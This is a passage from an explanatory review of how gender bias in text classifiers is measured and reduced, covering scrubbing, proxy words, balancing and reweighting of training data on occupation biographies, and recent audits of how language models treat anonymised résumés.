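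Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, tested scrubbed training data more broadly, using film reviews. They fine-tuned seven pre-trained BERT-type models to classify reviews as positive or negative. Before fine-tuning, they deleted gendered words from the training reviews using one of three lists: 5 pairs of pronouns, 17 pairs of mostly family words, or 341 pairs of all kinds. They made two versions of each test review, one with all gendered words male and one with all gendered words female, and measured the difference in predicted sentiment.

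Overall, deleting gendered words had no considerable effect on the difference between the scores that classifiers gave the male and female versions of a review. A classifier insensitive to these words would have given both versions the same score. Deletion reduced the difference for some models and increased it for others, and even the longest list of words did not solve the problem. Of all 63 classifiers in the study, including those trained on unchanged and gender-swapped reviews, 57 had a statistically significant difference, with 41 favouring the male version and 16 the female one. The exceptions that Jentzsch and Turan name were all trained on gender-swapped copies rather than scrubbed reviews.

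Jentzsch and Turan conclude that the bias came mainly from the pre-trained models. Their test is limited as evidence about scrubbing because even a very small difference is statistically significant with thousands of reviews, and because film reviews lack the strong link between gender and label found in the biographies. The training data therefore had less bias that deleting gendered words could remove.

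### Identity terms in toxic comments

Steed and colleagues tested the role of pre-training by comparing a pre-trained model with one without pre-training. The task was to recognise toxic comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones likely to drive people out of a discussion. The data were nearly 130,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Classifiers trained on such data tend to flag harmless comments as toxic when they mention groups such as gay people, so a website that relied on these classifiers could censor those groups.

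Steed and colleagues compared the false positive rate for comments containing each of 50 identity terms, including "gay", "queer" and "Jewish", to the overall rate. They then removed comments with these terms from the training data and fine-tuned RoBERTa again. Unlike scrubbing biographies, which removes single words, this removed whole comments, so the classifier received no task examples containing the terms.

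They repeated the experiment with a version of RoBERTa that started from random parameters. The table gives the correlation, across terms, between each classifier's biases and those of the ordinary pre-trained classifier. A value near one means that the same terms remained the most affected.

| Comments removed from the training data | Pre-trained | Without pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (the reference) | 0.64 |
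| Toxic comments that mention a term | 0.99 | −0.11 |
| All comments that mention a term | 0.93 | 0.09 |

For the pre-trained model, removing every mention barely changed which groups were most affected. Without pre-training, the original pattern disappeared. The 0.09 should be compared with 0.64, because the lack of pre-training had already changed the pattern before Steed and colleagues removed any comments. Their model without pre-training is also not a practical alternative, because its accuracy was only 67.4%, compared with 94.3% for the pre-trained model.

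The correlations also do not measure the overall size of the biases. In a regression on the pre-trained models with comments removed, Steed and colleagues found that a 10% decrease in mentions of a term was associated with a 7.2% decrease in its false positive rate. Removing comments may therefore have reduced the errors somewhat while leaving the same groups worst affected.

A classifier can be biased against a word that its task data never contained. Suppose, as a simplification, that it gives each comment the score $w\cdot c$, where $c$ is the encoder's vector for the comment and $w$ is a set of weights. Fine-tuning on insults adjusts $w$ so that vectors like those of insults receive high scores. If people often use "gay" as an insult in the pre-training text, the encoder may already give the word a similar vector, so it receives a high score too. With a randomly initialised encoder, the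 word's vector has no such connection to insults. Its score depends on chance and varies between runs, so averaging over ten runs, as Steed and colleagues did, should leave little consistent pattern.

Steed and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but as speculation. They observed that their model labelled a text consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic. They also found that the task data can create the bias without pre-training. When even a few comments with such a term remained, the randomly initialised model developed the same biases as the pre-trained one.

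Panda and colleagues add that BERT's pre-training links identity terms to the words around them, because the model learns to predict a hidden term from its neighbours and a hidden neighbour partly from the term. If only the term is masked in the task data, the classifier can still learn the old association from the neighbouring words.

Their results with BERT fit this account. On a test set of artificial sentences, masking the identity terms in the training data barely changed the average false positive rate, which went from 7.3% to 7.7%. When D-Bias also masked the associated words, the rate fell to 1.8%, and accuracy improved slightly. The original classifier had flagged practically every harmless sentence containing "gay" or "homosexual", and for these words the rate fell by more than 60%.

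Masking identity terms in website comments would prevent a toxicity classifier from basing its predictions on the terms themselves. But some comments are toxic because of the group they attack, and masking would hide which group that is. Removing pronouns loses less useful information when the task is to identify a person's occupation.

Changing the pre-training data addresses these associations at their source. *Rewriting History* (2025) took language models of two sizes and, partway through pre-training, swapped the pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions. Afterwards, both models had a smaller gap in accuracy between sentences that fit a gender stereotype and sentences that contradict it. The one-billion-parameter model started with the larger gap and improved more. Developers who fine-tune an encoder that has already been pre-trained cannot make this change themselves.

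## Gender information that survives removal

Scrubbing guarantees equal true positive rates only if women and men in the same occupation write alike apart from the deleted words. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this condition through one of its consequences. In a sample with as many women as men in every occupation, Bayes' rule would give

$$P(G=\text{female} \mid \tilde{X}=x, Y=y) = P(G=\text{female} \mid Y=y) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

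for every scrubbed text $x$. No program could then guess the subject's gender correctly more than half the time, except by luck.

### Guessing gender from scrubbed biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues kept the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies of each gender. They drew 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each, 42,000 people in total. Without this balancing, a classifier could do well by guessing that nurses are women and surgeons are men. They then trained classifiers to predict gender from the scrubbed texts and tested them on biographies balanced in the same way. A bag-of-words model was right 65.5% of the time and a recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing, so scrubbing did not remove all the information about gender.

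The accuracy also gives a minimum for how different the texts are. Let $D_y$ be the total variation distance between the women's and the men's texts in occupation $y$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups give to any one set of texts. In a balanced sample, the best possible accuracy at guessing gender within the occupation is

$$A_y = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D_y)$$

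An accuracy of 68.2% therefore requires an average distance of at least $2 \times 0.682 - 1 = 0.364$. The TPR gap is also a difference between two such probabilities, where the set is the texts that the classifier assigns to $y$, so it can't be larger than $D_y$. A distance of 0.364 allows a gap of up to 36 points, but a classifier that ignored the words in which women's and men's biographies differ would have no gap.

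Orgad and colleagues obtained almost the same accuracy with a newer model, RoBERTa. A probe, a small classifier trained on RoBERTa's vectors, identified gender in 68.8% of scrubbed biographies, compared with 90.7% of the originals. Scrubbing removed more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the remaining differences may arise because women and men in the same occupation describe themselves differently or have different specialisms. The distinction matters to a developer because a specialism is often good evidence of the occupation, while a detail of self-description, such as a mention of a spouse, usually is not.

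### Which words act as proxies

To find the words responsible, De-Arteaga and colleagues took the recurrent network they had trained to predict gender from scrubbed text and added up the attention weights each word received across the test biographies. The words with the highest totals were, in order, "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", and the same five ranked highest in repeated runs.

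An occupation classifier may not use every word that predicts gender, so De-Arteaga and colleagues compared two classifiers, one trained with gender indicators and one without. The one trained without them gave more weight to "women" in every occupation. It also gave more weight to "husband" and "wife", but by a smaller amount. They concluded that the classifier used these words as proxies once the pronouns were removed.

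Part of the increase may be arithmetic, because the weights add up to one and deleting some words raises the share of the rest. If the pronouns and titles had held 20% of the total weight and nothing else changed, every other word's weight would rise by a quarter. The comparison would have been more convincing if De-Arteaga and colleagues had also deleted "women" and measured how many predictions changed.

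The scrubbed classifier also gave weight to the proxy "women" in occupations where the TPR gap was small or absent. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use gender to separate similar occupations with very different shares of women, such as physician and surgeon.

Orgad and colleagues searched for proxies by deleting words in rounds. They trained a logistic regression to predict gender from the words in the scrubbed biographies, giving each word a weight. They deleted the ten words with the strongest weights for each gender, trained a new model on the remaining text, and repeated the process. A single round can miss proxies because related words carry overlapping information about gender. If most biographies that mention "children" also mention "husband", the model may give "children" little weight until "husband" is deleted.

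They ran the procedure on all the biographies and then on those of nurses alone. These are some of the words that it found:

| Biographies | Words that predicted a woman | Words that predicted a man |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations | husband, women, nurse, children, reading, families, love | chief, computer, software, sports, theory, security |
| Nurses only | husband, women, midwife, providing, faculty | emergency, forces, mental, registered, president |

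Many words in the first row reflect the different jobs that women and men hold. "Nurse" predicts a woman because most nurses are women, and "software" predicts a man because most software engineers are men. Everyone in the second row is a nurse, so occupation cannot explain the words there. Some of them probably refer to specialisms, such as midwifery, emergency care and mental health, while "husband" is unrelated to the work. Both explanations from De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore seem to apply, even within a single occupation.

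### Deleting the proxies as well

A developer could respond by deleting proxies along with the gender indicators. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, tried this with BERT on biographies that already lacked pronouns. They used BERT's last four layers to compute a vector for every word in the biographies, then searched for words whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as those of "he" or "she". After leaving out rare words and checking by hand that the others were related to gender, they deleted the top 75 and fine-tuned BERT on the edited biographies.

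They measured bias as a ratio rather than a difference:

$$\log \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{she},y}}{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{he},y}}$$

This value is zero when the two rates are equal and negative when the classifier misses a larger share of women than of men. For the surgeons in the bag-of-words example, with rates of 54.5% and 71%, it would be about −0.26. Deleting the 75 words moved the values closer to zero in every occupation.

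Baksi and colleagues also chose words by how far each word's vector extended along a gender direction like the one Prost and colleagues used. Deleting the words above a threshold reduced the bias by a similar amount. To check this score, they averaged it over each biography and guessed the subject's gender from the average, with 96% accuracy. They don't say whether the pronouns were still in the text for this check, but they probably were, because 96% is far above the 65–69% that other researchers obtained from scrubbed biographies.

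The result is hard to apply because Baksi and colleagues do not list the 75 words or report how accurately BERT predicted occupations after the deletion. Without the list, readers cannot tell whether the improvement comes mainly from obvious words such as "husband" and "mother", which a longer scrubbing list would include anyway. The closest available evidence on accuracy comes from Panda and colleagues' D-Bias, which narrowed the TPR gap more than masking pronouns alone did but lowered accuracy.

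Real job applications show the same trade-off. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) used 709,000 résumés that IT firms had received from applicants who reported their gender. They removed gender-predictive words in stages, measuring each time how well a model could still predict gender and how well a screening algorithm worked. This removed much of the gender information, but after a certain point the screening algorithm performed worse.

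Parasurama and Sedoc also removed the gender direction from the word vectors and found that this did not hide gender effectively. In Prost and colleagues' experiment on the biographies, a similar method reduced the TPR gap as much as scrubbing did. These results are compatible because a classifier can treat women and men more equally even when its input still reveals their gender.

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that deleting every word correlated with gender would not be feasible. They plotted each word's frequency against its correlation with gender and found too many correlated words to remove. Even if each clue is weak, the clues add up. Suppose that a biography contains ten words, each 1.2 times as common in women's biographies as in men's, and that the words occur independently of one another once gender is fixed. Together they multiply the odds that the subject is a woman by

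$$1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$$

In a balanced sample, that makes the probability 86%. Words in real text are not independent, so the true figure would usually be lower. Still, deleting only the strongest proxies would leave many weak ones.

"Husband" and "mother" reveal a lot about gender and little about most occupations, so removing them should reduce accuracy only slightly. A developer who scrubs text therefore has good reason to remove family words but keep words such as "midwife" that also describe the work.

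### Unequal treatment among women

The TPR gap compares averages for women and men, so it cannot detect whether a classifier classifies some women correctly more often than others because of how their biographies are written. *Social Norm Bias* (Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem, which it defines as an association between a classifier's predictions and how closely people conform to gender norms.

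To score how typical of women each biography is, they first trained a logistic regression to predict from the scrubbed text whether the subject uses "she". They weighted the examples so that women and men counted equally in every occupation. The model was right 68% of the time. The score, written $N(x)$ here, is the model's predicted probability of "she".

To check that the score reflects norms outside the dataset, Cheng and colleagues compared the model's word weights with US university students' ratings of how feminine or masculine 600 words were. The rank correlation was 0.68.

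For the women in each occupation $c$, they then calculated $r_c$, the rank correlation between $N(x)$ and the probability that an occupation classifier gives to $c$. If $r_c$ is negative for surgeons, the classifier is more confident about female surgeons whose biographies read like men's. The final measure, $\rho$, is the rank correlation across occupations between $r_c$ and the share of women. A high value means that the classifier tends to favour masculine-sounding women in mostly male occupations and feminine-sounding women in mostly female ones.

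This bias can persist even when the TPR gap is zero. One way to close the gap is to leave the classifier unchanged and use a different decision threshold for each gender. Suppose four female surgeons score 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier recognises two of them, or 50%. If it recognises 75% of male surgeons, lowering the women's threshold to 0.35 makes the rates equal. But the order of the four women stays the same, so if the woman whose biography reads as most feminine has the lowest score, the classifier still misses her.

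Cheng and colleagues compared separate thresholds with reweighting, which makes women and men count equally within each occupation during training. In both cases, they removed names, pronouns and titles from the training biographies. The last column shows the same measurement with a norm score that uses only words irrelevant to the occupation.

| Classifier | Method | TPR gap (points) | $\rho$ | $\rho$, irrelevant words only |
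|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Reweighting | 7.8 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Bag of words | Separate thresholds | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Word embeddings | Reweighting | 6.1 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Word embeddings | Separate thresholds | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| BERT | Reweighting | 11 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| BERT | Separate thresholds | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |

Separate thresholds leave the order within each gender unchanged, so the $\rho$ values in those rows also apply to a classifier with no intervention. Reweighting barely changed $\rho$ for the bag-of-words model and BERT and lowered it slightly for word embeddings.

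The last column is based on norm scores that exclude words relevant to the occupation. A classifier that looks for software engineers has a legitimate reason to use "computer", even though the word is slightly more typical of men's biographies. Cheng and colleagues treated a word as relevant to an occupation if both the women and the men in that occupation used it significantly more than other people of their gender did. This left about 40% of the words as irrelevant.

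With the new scores, $\rho$ remained clearly positive for the bag-of-words model but was close to zero for BERT. Cheng and colleagues say the trends are the same, but BERT's figures don't support this. Most of the association they measured in BERT may come from words legitimately useful for predicting the occupation. The new scores also predict gender less accurately, at 61% on average, which would weaken any correlation. The evidence for social norm bias is therefore good for the simpler classifiers but uncertain for BERT.

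Reducing this bias can conflict with reducing the TPR gap. Of the five versions of the bag-of-words model, the one with adversarial training had the lowest $\rho$, 0.41, but the largest TPR gap, 14 points. Adversarial training penalises a classifier when a second model can work out gender from its predictions. Cheng and colleagues also tried to extend the analysis to people who use non-binary pronouns, but the occupation with the most such biographies, professor, had only 21, which was too few for a reliable result.

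### Anonymised résumés and current language models

Two audits from 2026 examine what language models can infer from résumés without names. They test the input to trained models rather than the training data, but they show how much gender information can remain in a résumé that an employer would consider anonymous.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, based their audit on 100 job advertisements from Singapore. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one neutral résumé for each. The researchers then made 40 variants of each résumé, covering two genders and four ethnic groups, by adding a short section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. A man's résumé might mention building custom PCs, and a woman's baking pastries. Including the neutral originals, there were 4,100 résumés, and those for the same job had identical qualifications.

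The 18 models in the audit, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could usually identify the intended gender. To find out which details revealed it, Tan and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Flash different amounts of the added section. The score is F1 averaged over the two genders, and guessing would produce a score of around 0.5 or below.

| Details visible | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
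| Languages | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.98 |

Languages revealed ethnicity but not gender, while each of the other details made gender easier to identify. Thirty-two volunteers who saw all four details could also identify gender, with an F1 of 0.96.

Tan and colleagues then asked the models to assess the candidates. When the models scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100, men's résumés ranked above women's in all four ethnic groups, by about one place out of eight. When the models instead chose between an altered résumé and its neutral original, men did better among Chinese and Caucasian candidates and worse among Malay and Indian ones. Ethnicity had a larger and more consistent effect than gender. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce the differences.

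The audit probably overstates how easily gender can be read from ordinary résumés, because the researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details. Cue strength also mattered in *Beyond the Name* (2026), an audit of ethnic rather than gender cues, where the models reached the maximum score of 1.000 with prominent cues and differed meaningfully only when the cues were faint. Some of the Singapore details may also be relevant to the job. A recruiter could reasonably value membership of a robotics club, for example. However, the groups ranked similarly in mostly male, mostly female and mixed occupations, so job relevance is unlikely to explain all of the differences between them.

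In the second audit, the gender information came from the language models that wrote the résumés. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names, half female and half male. Each model turned all 1,200 combinations into German résumés. Since each profile appeared with every name, any systematic difference between the women's and men's résumés came from the model's response to the name.

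The researchers then removed the names and personal details and neutralised gendered word forms. German job titles often have a female ending, so they changed "Beraterin" (female consultant) to "Berater". They also merged pairs such as "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" (male and female specialist) into a single form. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the gender of the original name and tested it on résumés from profiles not used in training.

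The method's accuracy was 87.7% for résumés by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 82.5% for those by GPT-4o-mini. For résumés by three smaller Qwen 3 models, accuracy ranged from 62% to 69%, depending on model size and settings. The same method could barely distinguish German from Turkish names, with an accuracy of 50% to 57%.

The strongest clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist. For the three models whose word lists Leininger and colleagues give, it predicted a female name in all 30 repetitions of the test. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to write "Fachmann" instead, and Gemini used "Profi" (professional). Merging "Fachmann" with "Fachfrau" did not remove the clue, because the models usually described women as "Fachkraft". Merging all four words into one would remove it, but Leininger and colleagues did not test how much accuracy would remain.

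The study did not measure hiring decisions, so it's unclear whether a screening system would treat these résumés differently. Its main practical lesson is that an applicant or company using a language model to write or summarise a résumé should leave out the name before the model processes the text, because removing it afterwards does not change the model's wording.

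## Balancing the genders within each label

Scrubbing leaves proxies for gender in the text, and a developer cannot delete them all without also deleting information about the label. Balancing changes how many women and men appear under each label, without changing the text. A classifier trained on the balanced data can still tell from a pronoun that a biography describes a woman, but the pronoun no longer helps it choose an occupation.

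### How a visible pronoun stops being evidence

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2024), in *Balancing the Scales*, count 1,972 women and 11,301 men among the surgeons in the biographies dataset, and 17,236 women and 1,735 men among the nurses. If every woman's biography contains "she" and no man's does, the pronoun multiplies the odds of surgeon over nurse by

$$\frac{P(\text{she} \mid \text{surgeon})}{P(\text{she} \mid \text{nurse})} = \frac{1{,}972/13{,}273}{17{,}236/18{,}971} \approx \frac{0.149}{0.909} \approx 0.16$$

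The word "she" therefore divides the odds that a biography describes a surgeon rather than a nurse by about 6. Suppose a developer discards biographies of male surgeons and female nurses at random until each occupation has as many women as men. That leaves 1,972 surgeons and 1,735 nurses of each gender. Half the biographies under either label now contain "she", so the ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the pronoun is no longer evidence for either occupation.

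The same thing happens to some proxies, even if the developer has never identified them. Suppose a word occurs in 20% of women's biographies and 10% of men's, whatever the occupation. Its frequency among surgeons is 0.149 × 20% + 0.851 × 10%, or about 11.5%. Among nurses it is 0.909 × 20% + 0.091 × 10%, or about 19.1%. The word's presence therefore multiplies the odds that a biography is a surgeon's rather than a nurse's by 0.60, although the word has nothing to do with either job. After balancing, it occurs in 15% of the biographies under each label.

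| Training data | Effect of "she" on the odds of surgeon over nurse | Effect of the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | × 0.16 | × 0.60 |
| Pronouns scrubbed | none, because the word is gone | × 0.60 |
| Balanced within each label | × 1 | × 1 |

Scrubbing makes the proxy more useful to the classifier. While the text contains "she" or "he", the proxy adds nothing, because the pronoun already gives the gender. Without the pronouns, the proxy is one of the remaining signs of gender, and the classifier can use its factor of 0.60.

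In general, let $\pi_y$ be the share of women in occupation $y$, and let $q_f$ and $q_m$ be the word's frequency in women's and men's texts. The word's frequency in the occupation is then

$$P(w \mid y) = \pi_y\, q_f + (1-\pi_y)\, q_m$$

The occupation affects how common the word is only through $\pi_y$, the share of women in occupation $y$. If $\pi_y$ is the same for every occupation, the word is equally common under every label. Having 30% women in every occupation would work as well as having 50%.

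### What balancing assumes

The calculation assumes that the word's link to gender is the same in every occupation. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of this condition for the whole input. In a biography, $R$ is the part that carries signs of gender, and $S$ is the part that carries information about the occupation. Among people of the same gender, $R$ must be unrelated to both the occupation and $S$. Among people with the same occupation, $S$ must be unrelated to gender.

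Under these conditions, the probability of an occupation given the text is, in the original data,

$$P(y \mid r,s) \propto P(y)\,P(s \mid y)\sum_{g} P(g \mid y)\,P(r \mid g)$$

and in the balanced data, whose probabilities are written $Q$,

$$Q(y \mid r,s) \propto Q(y)\,P(s \mid y)\sum_{g} Q(g)\,P(r \mid g)$$

The sum in the second formula is the same for every occupation, so it cancels, and the best possible classifier uses only $S$. Because $S$ has the same distribution for women and men in the same occupation, the classifier has the same true positive rate for both.

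This condition is weaker than the one scrubbing requires, because it allows women and men in the same occupation to write differently, as long as the differences are the same in every occupation. For example, female surgeons may mention husbands more often than male surgeons do, as long as the gap is equally large among nurses and professors.

This condition also fails in real biographies. "Midwife" is more common in female nurses' biographies than in male nurses', but it is rare in those of surgeons of either gender. Suppose that a word occurs in 40% of female nurses' biographies, 20% of female surgeons' and 10% of men's in both occupations. Before balancing, the word's presence multiplies the odds of surgeon over nurse by 0.31. After balancing, it occurs in 15% of surgeons' biographies and 25% of nurses', so the factor is 0.60. The word is still evidence against "surgeon", and it occurs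 twice as often in female surgeons' biographies as in male surgeons'. Balancing therefore weakens the effect but can leave a TPR gap.

Schrouff and colleagues tested their conditions on images of handwritten digits, where they could control every statistical link. The classifier had to decide whether a digit was small or large. A strip of red or blue noise at the top of the image stood in for gender, and its colour strongly predicted the label in the unbalanced training set. In the test images, colour and label were not linked.

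| Training images | Test accuracy | Accuracy for the worst combination of label and colour |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Balanced, but with a second clue linked to the label | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Balanced, but with a colour that also depends on the label | 67.2% | 0.0% |

When the conditions held, balancing worked well. In the third row, the images also contained a green cross whose position was related to the label, and the researchers balanced only the colour. Similarly, if surgeons are older than personal trainers in a set of biographies, balancing the genders does not stop a classifier from using graduation dates. In the last row, one of the two colours occurred only with one label, so it remained a perfect clue to that label after balancing. The classifier then failed on almost every test image that combined this colour with the other label.

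The conditions are more plausible for occupations than for some other labels. A person's occupation shapes their biography, whereas readers judge a product review's helpfulness after reading it. When the label depends on the text, as it does for reviews, content that is unrelated to the protected attribute overall can become related to it among texts with the same label. When Schrouff and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict the helpfulness of Amazon reviews, with artificial word endings in place of gender, balancing made the groups' results more equal but greatly reduced accuracy.

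### Three targets

"Balanced" can mean at least three things. Let $Q$ again be the distribution of the balanced data, and let $K$ be the number of labels, here 28.

| Target | Condition |
|---|---|
| Equal totals | $Q(G=\text{female}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ |
| Equality within labels | $Q(G=\text{female} \mid Y=y) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ for every label $y$ |
| Equality across all cells | $Q(G=g, Y=y) = \tfrac{1}{2K}$ for every gender $g$ and label $y$ |

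A cell is one combination of gender and label, such as female surgeons. If all cells are the same size, every label has the same number of examples, so the data contain as many rappers as professors. Each label also has equal numbers of women and men, which makes the total numbers of women and men equal too.

A dataset can have equal numbers of women and men overall and still link gender to occupation. If it contains equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and all the nurses are women and all the surgeons are men, a classifier can predict the occupation perfectly from the word "she". Gender-swapped augmentation balances the genders within each label because each swapped copy keeps the label of the original.

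An older method keeps the overall numbers of women and men as well as the size of every label. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, gave each example the weight

$$w_{y,g} = \frac{P(Y=y)\,P(G=g)}{P(Y=y,\,G=g)}$$

which is the frequency that its cell would have if gender and label were independent, divided by the cell's actual frequency. In their example, five men and five women apply for jobs, and employers accept four of the men and two of the women. An accepted woman gets a weight of 1.5, a rejected woman 0.67, an accepted man 0.75 and a rejected man 2. The weighted acceptance rate is then 60% for both genders. In the biographies, this method would make women 46% of every occupation, their share of the whole dataset. That is enough to make "she" uninformative.

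Researchers name these methods inconsistently. Schrouff and colleagues call the method with these weights "joint balancing", while others use "joint balance" for equality across all cells.

### Subsampling, oversampling and reweighting

A developer can reach any of the three targets by discarding examples, repeating them or weighting them. For equality within labels, the procedures are as follows:

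- **Subsampling:** for each label, keep everyone of the less common gender and draw an equal number of the other gender at random, without replacement. Discard the rest.
- **Oversampling:** for each label, keep everyone and add randomly chosen repeats from the less common gender until the numbers match.
- **Reweighting:** keep every example once and multiply its loss by a weight that is larger for the less common gender.

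The developer can equalize the total numbers of women and men by subsampling the larger group or oversampling the smaller one, regardless of label. The developer can also make every combination of gender and label the same size, either by subsampling them all to the size of the smallest or by oversampling them all to the size of the largest.

With reweighting, the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{y_i,g_i}\,\ell_i$$

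where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss for example $i$ and $n$ is the number of examples. If $n_y$, $n_g$ and $n_{y,g}$ are the sizes of a label, a gender and a cell, these weights reach the three targets and have an average of one:

| Target | Weight | Female surgeon | Male surgeon | Female nurse | Male nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal totals | $n/(2n_g)$ | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| Within labels | $n_y/(2n_{y,g})$ | 3.37 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 5.47 |
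| All cells | $n/(2K\,n_{y,g})$ | 3.56 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 4.05 |

The three procedures can produce different models even when they have the same target, because repeated and discarded examples affect training differently. The developer also doesn't have to choose examples at random. In a variant that Kamiran and Calders call preferential sampling, a preliminary classifier scores the examples, and the developer discards or repeats those closest to its decision boundary. They reason that past discrimination is most likely to have affected borderline cases.

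### How much data each target costs

The counts that Eshuijs and colleagues published cover 182,102 women and 211,321 men, or 393,423 biographies in total. The size of the balanced dataset follows from the numbers in each occupation:

| Target | Biographies after subsampling | Biographies after oversampling |
|---|---|---|
| Equal totals | 364,204 | 422,642 |
| Within labels | 293,168 | 493,678 |
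| All cells | 7,616 | 3,629,920 |

Making all cells the same size requires discarding or duplicating so much data because the smallest cell, female rappers, has only 136 biographies. Subsampling reduces each of the 56 cells to that number, which discards 98% of the data. Oversampling instead raises every cell to 64,820 biographies, the size of the male professor cell, so each female rapper's biography appears about 477 times.

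Subsampling each label to equal numbers of women and men discards only a quarter of the data, but the loss is very uneven. Physicians are already almost balanced and keep 98% of their biographies, while dietitians, with 3,689 women and 289 men, keep 15%. This changes how common each occupation is. Professors go from 30% of the data to 36%, and dietitians fall from 1% to 0.2%, which makes the classifier less likely to predict "dietitian" for anyone. Reweighting keeps the occupations' shares the same, because the weights in each label add up to the label's original size.

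To subsample without changing the mix of occupations, a developer has to shrink every occupation by the same proportion as the most unbalanced one. For the biographies, this means keeping 15% of each occupation, or about 57,000 texts in total.

### Results with a fixed BERT encoder

In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) compared the three targets on about 257,000 training biographies. They kept BERT's weights fixed, averaged its vectors for all the words in a biography, and trained a small neural network to predict the occupation from the average. The gap is the root mean square of the TPR gaps across occupations, in percentage points.

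Eshuijs and colleagues later ran similar tests, also with a fixed BERT encoder, and so did Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*. Each table entry gives the accuracy in percent, followed by the gap.

| Training data | Han and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Eshuijs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82.3 / 16.0 | 82.2 / 16.7 | 81.0 / 16.4 |
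| Equal totals, reweighting | 82.3 / 15.6 | – | – |
| Equal totals, subsampling | 82.1 / 15.9 | – | – |
| Within labels, reweighting | 75.7 / 13.9 | – | 80.1 / 7.1 |
| Within labels, subsampling | 79.4 / 9.7 | 78.5 / 9.2 | 79.2 / 8.4 |
| All cells, reweighting | 74.7 / 7.4 | 76.2 / 8.6 | 72.1 / 6.1 |
| All cells, subsampling | 66.1 / 10.9 | – | – |

**Equal totals** changed almost nothing. Women already make up 46% of the dataset, so the weights are close to one. The weights also count women more by the same factor in every occupation, so nurses remain mostly female and surgeons mostly male. With these weights, the word "she" would still lower the odds of surgeon over nurse by a factor of about 5.5.

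Han and colleagues also used a dataset of tweets that shows the weakness of this target more clearly. The task was to classify each tweet as happy or sad, and the protected attribute was whether its language resembled African American or Standard American English. Each dialect and each sentiment made up half of the training data, but 80% of the African American English tweets were happy and 80% of the others were sad. Despite the equal totals, the gap was 31 points.

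When Han and colleagues used subsampling to balance the genders within each label, the gap fell by about 40%, but accuracy also fell by 2.9 points. One cause is that the test biographies keep the original imbalance, so a classifier that no longer uses gender loses information that would help it predict their labels. Another is that the training set shrank to 37,000 biographies. Ordinary subsampling within labels would leave about 190,000, and the smaller number matches the stricter version that keeps the mix of occupations unchanged.

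The lost data probably caused most of the drop in accuracy. Eshuijs and colleagues kept every biography and reweighted within labels, which lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points and reduced the gap by more than half. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) tested balancing within labels in *fairlib*, a software toolkit that Han, Baldwin and Cohn helped to develop, and accuracy rose from 82.3% to 83.8%. The fairness score, which would be 100 without any gap, rose from 85.1 to 90.5. Of the eight bias-reduction methods in that comparison, balancing was the only one that clearly improved both figures on the biographies.

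Han and colleagues' own result for reweighting within labels is the outlier, with low accuracy and a gap of 13.9. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that their own method is the same in theory but did much better in their implementation. The way each group chose its training settings may explain the difference. Han and colleagues chose the model with the smallest gap among those above a minimum accuracy, which for reweighting was 73.7% on the validation data. Eshuijs and colleagues chose the model with the best combination of accuracy and gap. A developer who gets a poor result from reweighting should therefore try other training settings before giving up on the method.

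**Equality across all cells** produced the smallest gaps with reweighting, but accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. Professors are 30% of the biographies, but under this target they account for 3.6% (one twenty-eighth) of the training loss. The classifier therefore predicts "professor" too rarely for a test set in which professors are common. Shen and colleagues add that the weights depend only on how common each cell is, not on how hard the occupation is to recognise.

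The smaller gap may partly reflect how researchers calculate it. The root mean square counts the gap for rappers as much as the gap for professors. This weighting also treats occupations equally, so training puts more emphasis on rare occupations, which often have the largest gaps. Subsampling to the same target left only about 5,000 training biographies, or 88 for each gender in each occupation. Accuracy fell to 66.1%, and the gap was larger than with subsampling within labels.

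Of the three targets, equality within labels is the best compromise for this task because it removes the link between gender and occupation without changing how common each occupation is.

### Adding gender to the input

If balancing works by making gender useless for predicting the label, giving the classifier explicit information about gender should do little harm. Two of the studies tested this. Han and colleagues built a network with an extra component for each gender and used the person's gender label to select one. On unbalanced data, this increased the gap from 16.0 to 19.2 points. On data balanced within labels, the gap was 9.7 points without the extra components and 9.2 with them.

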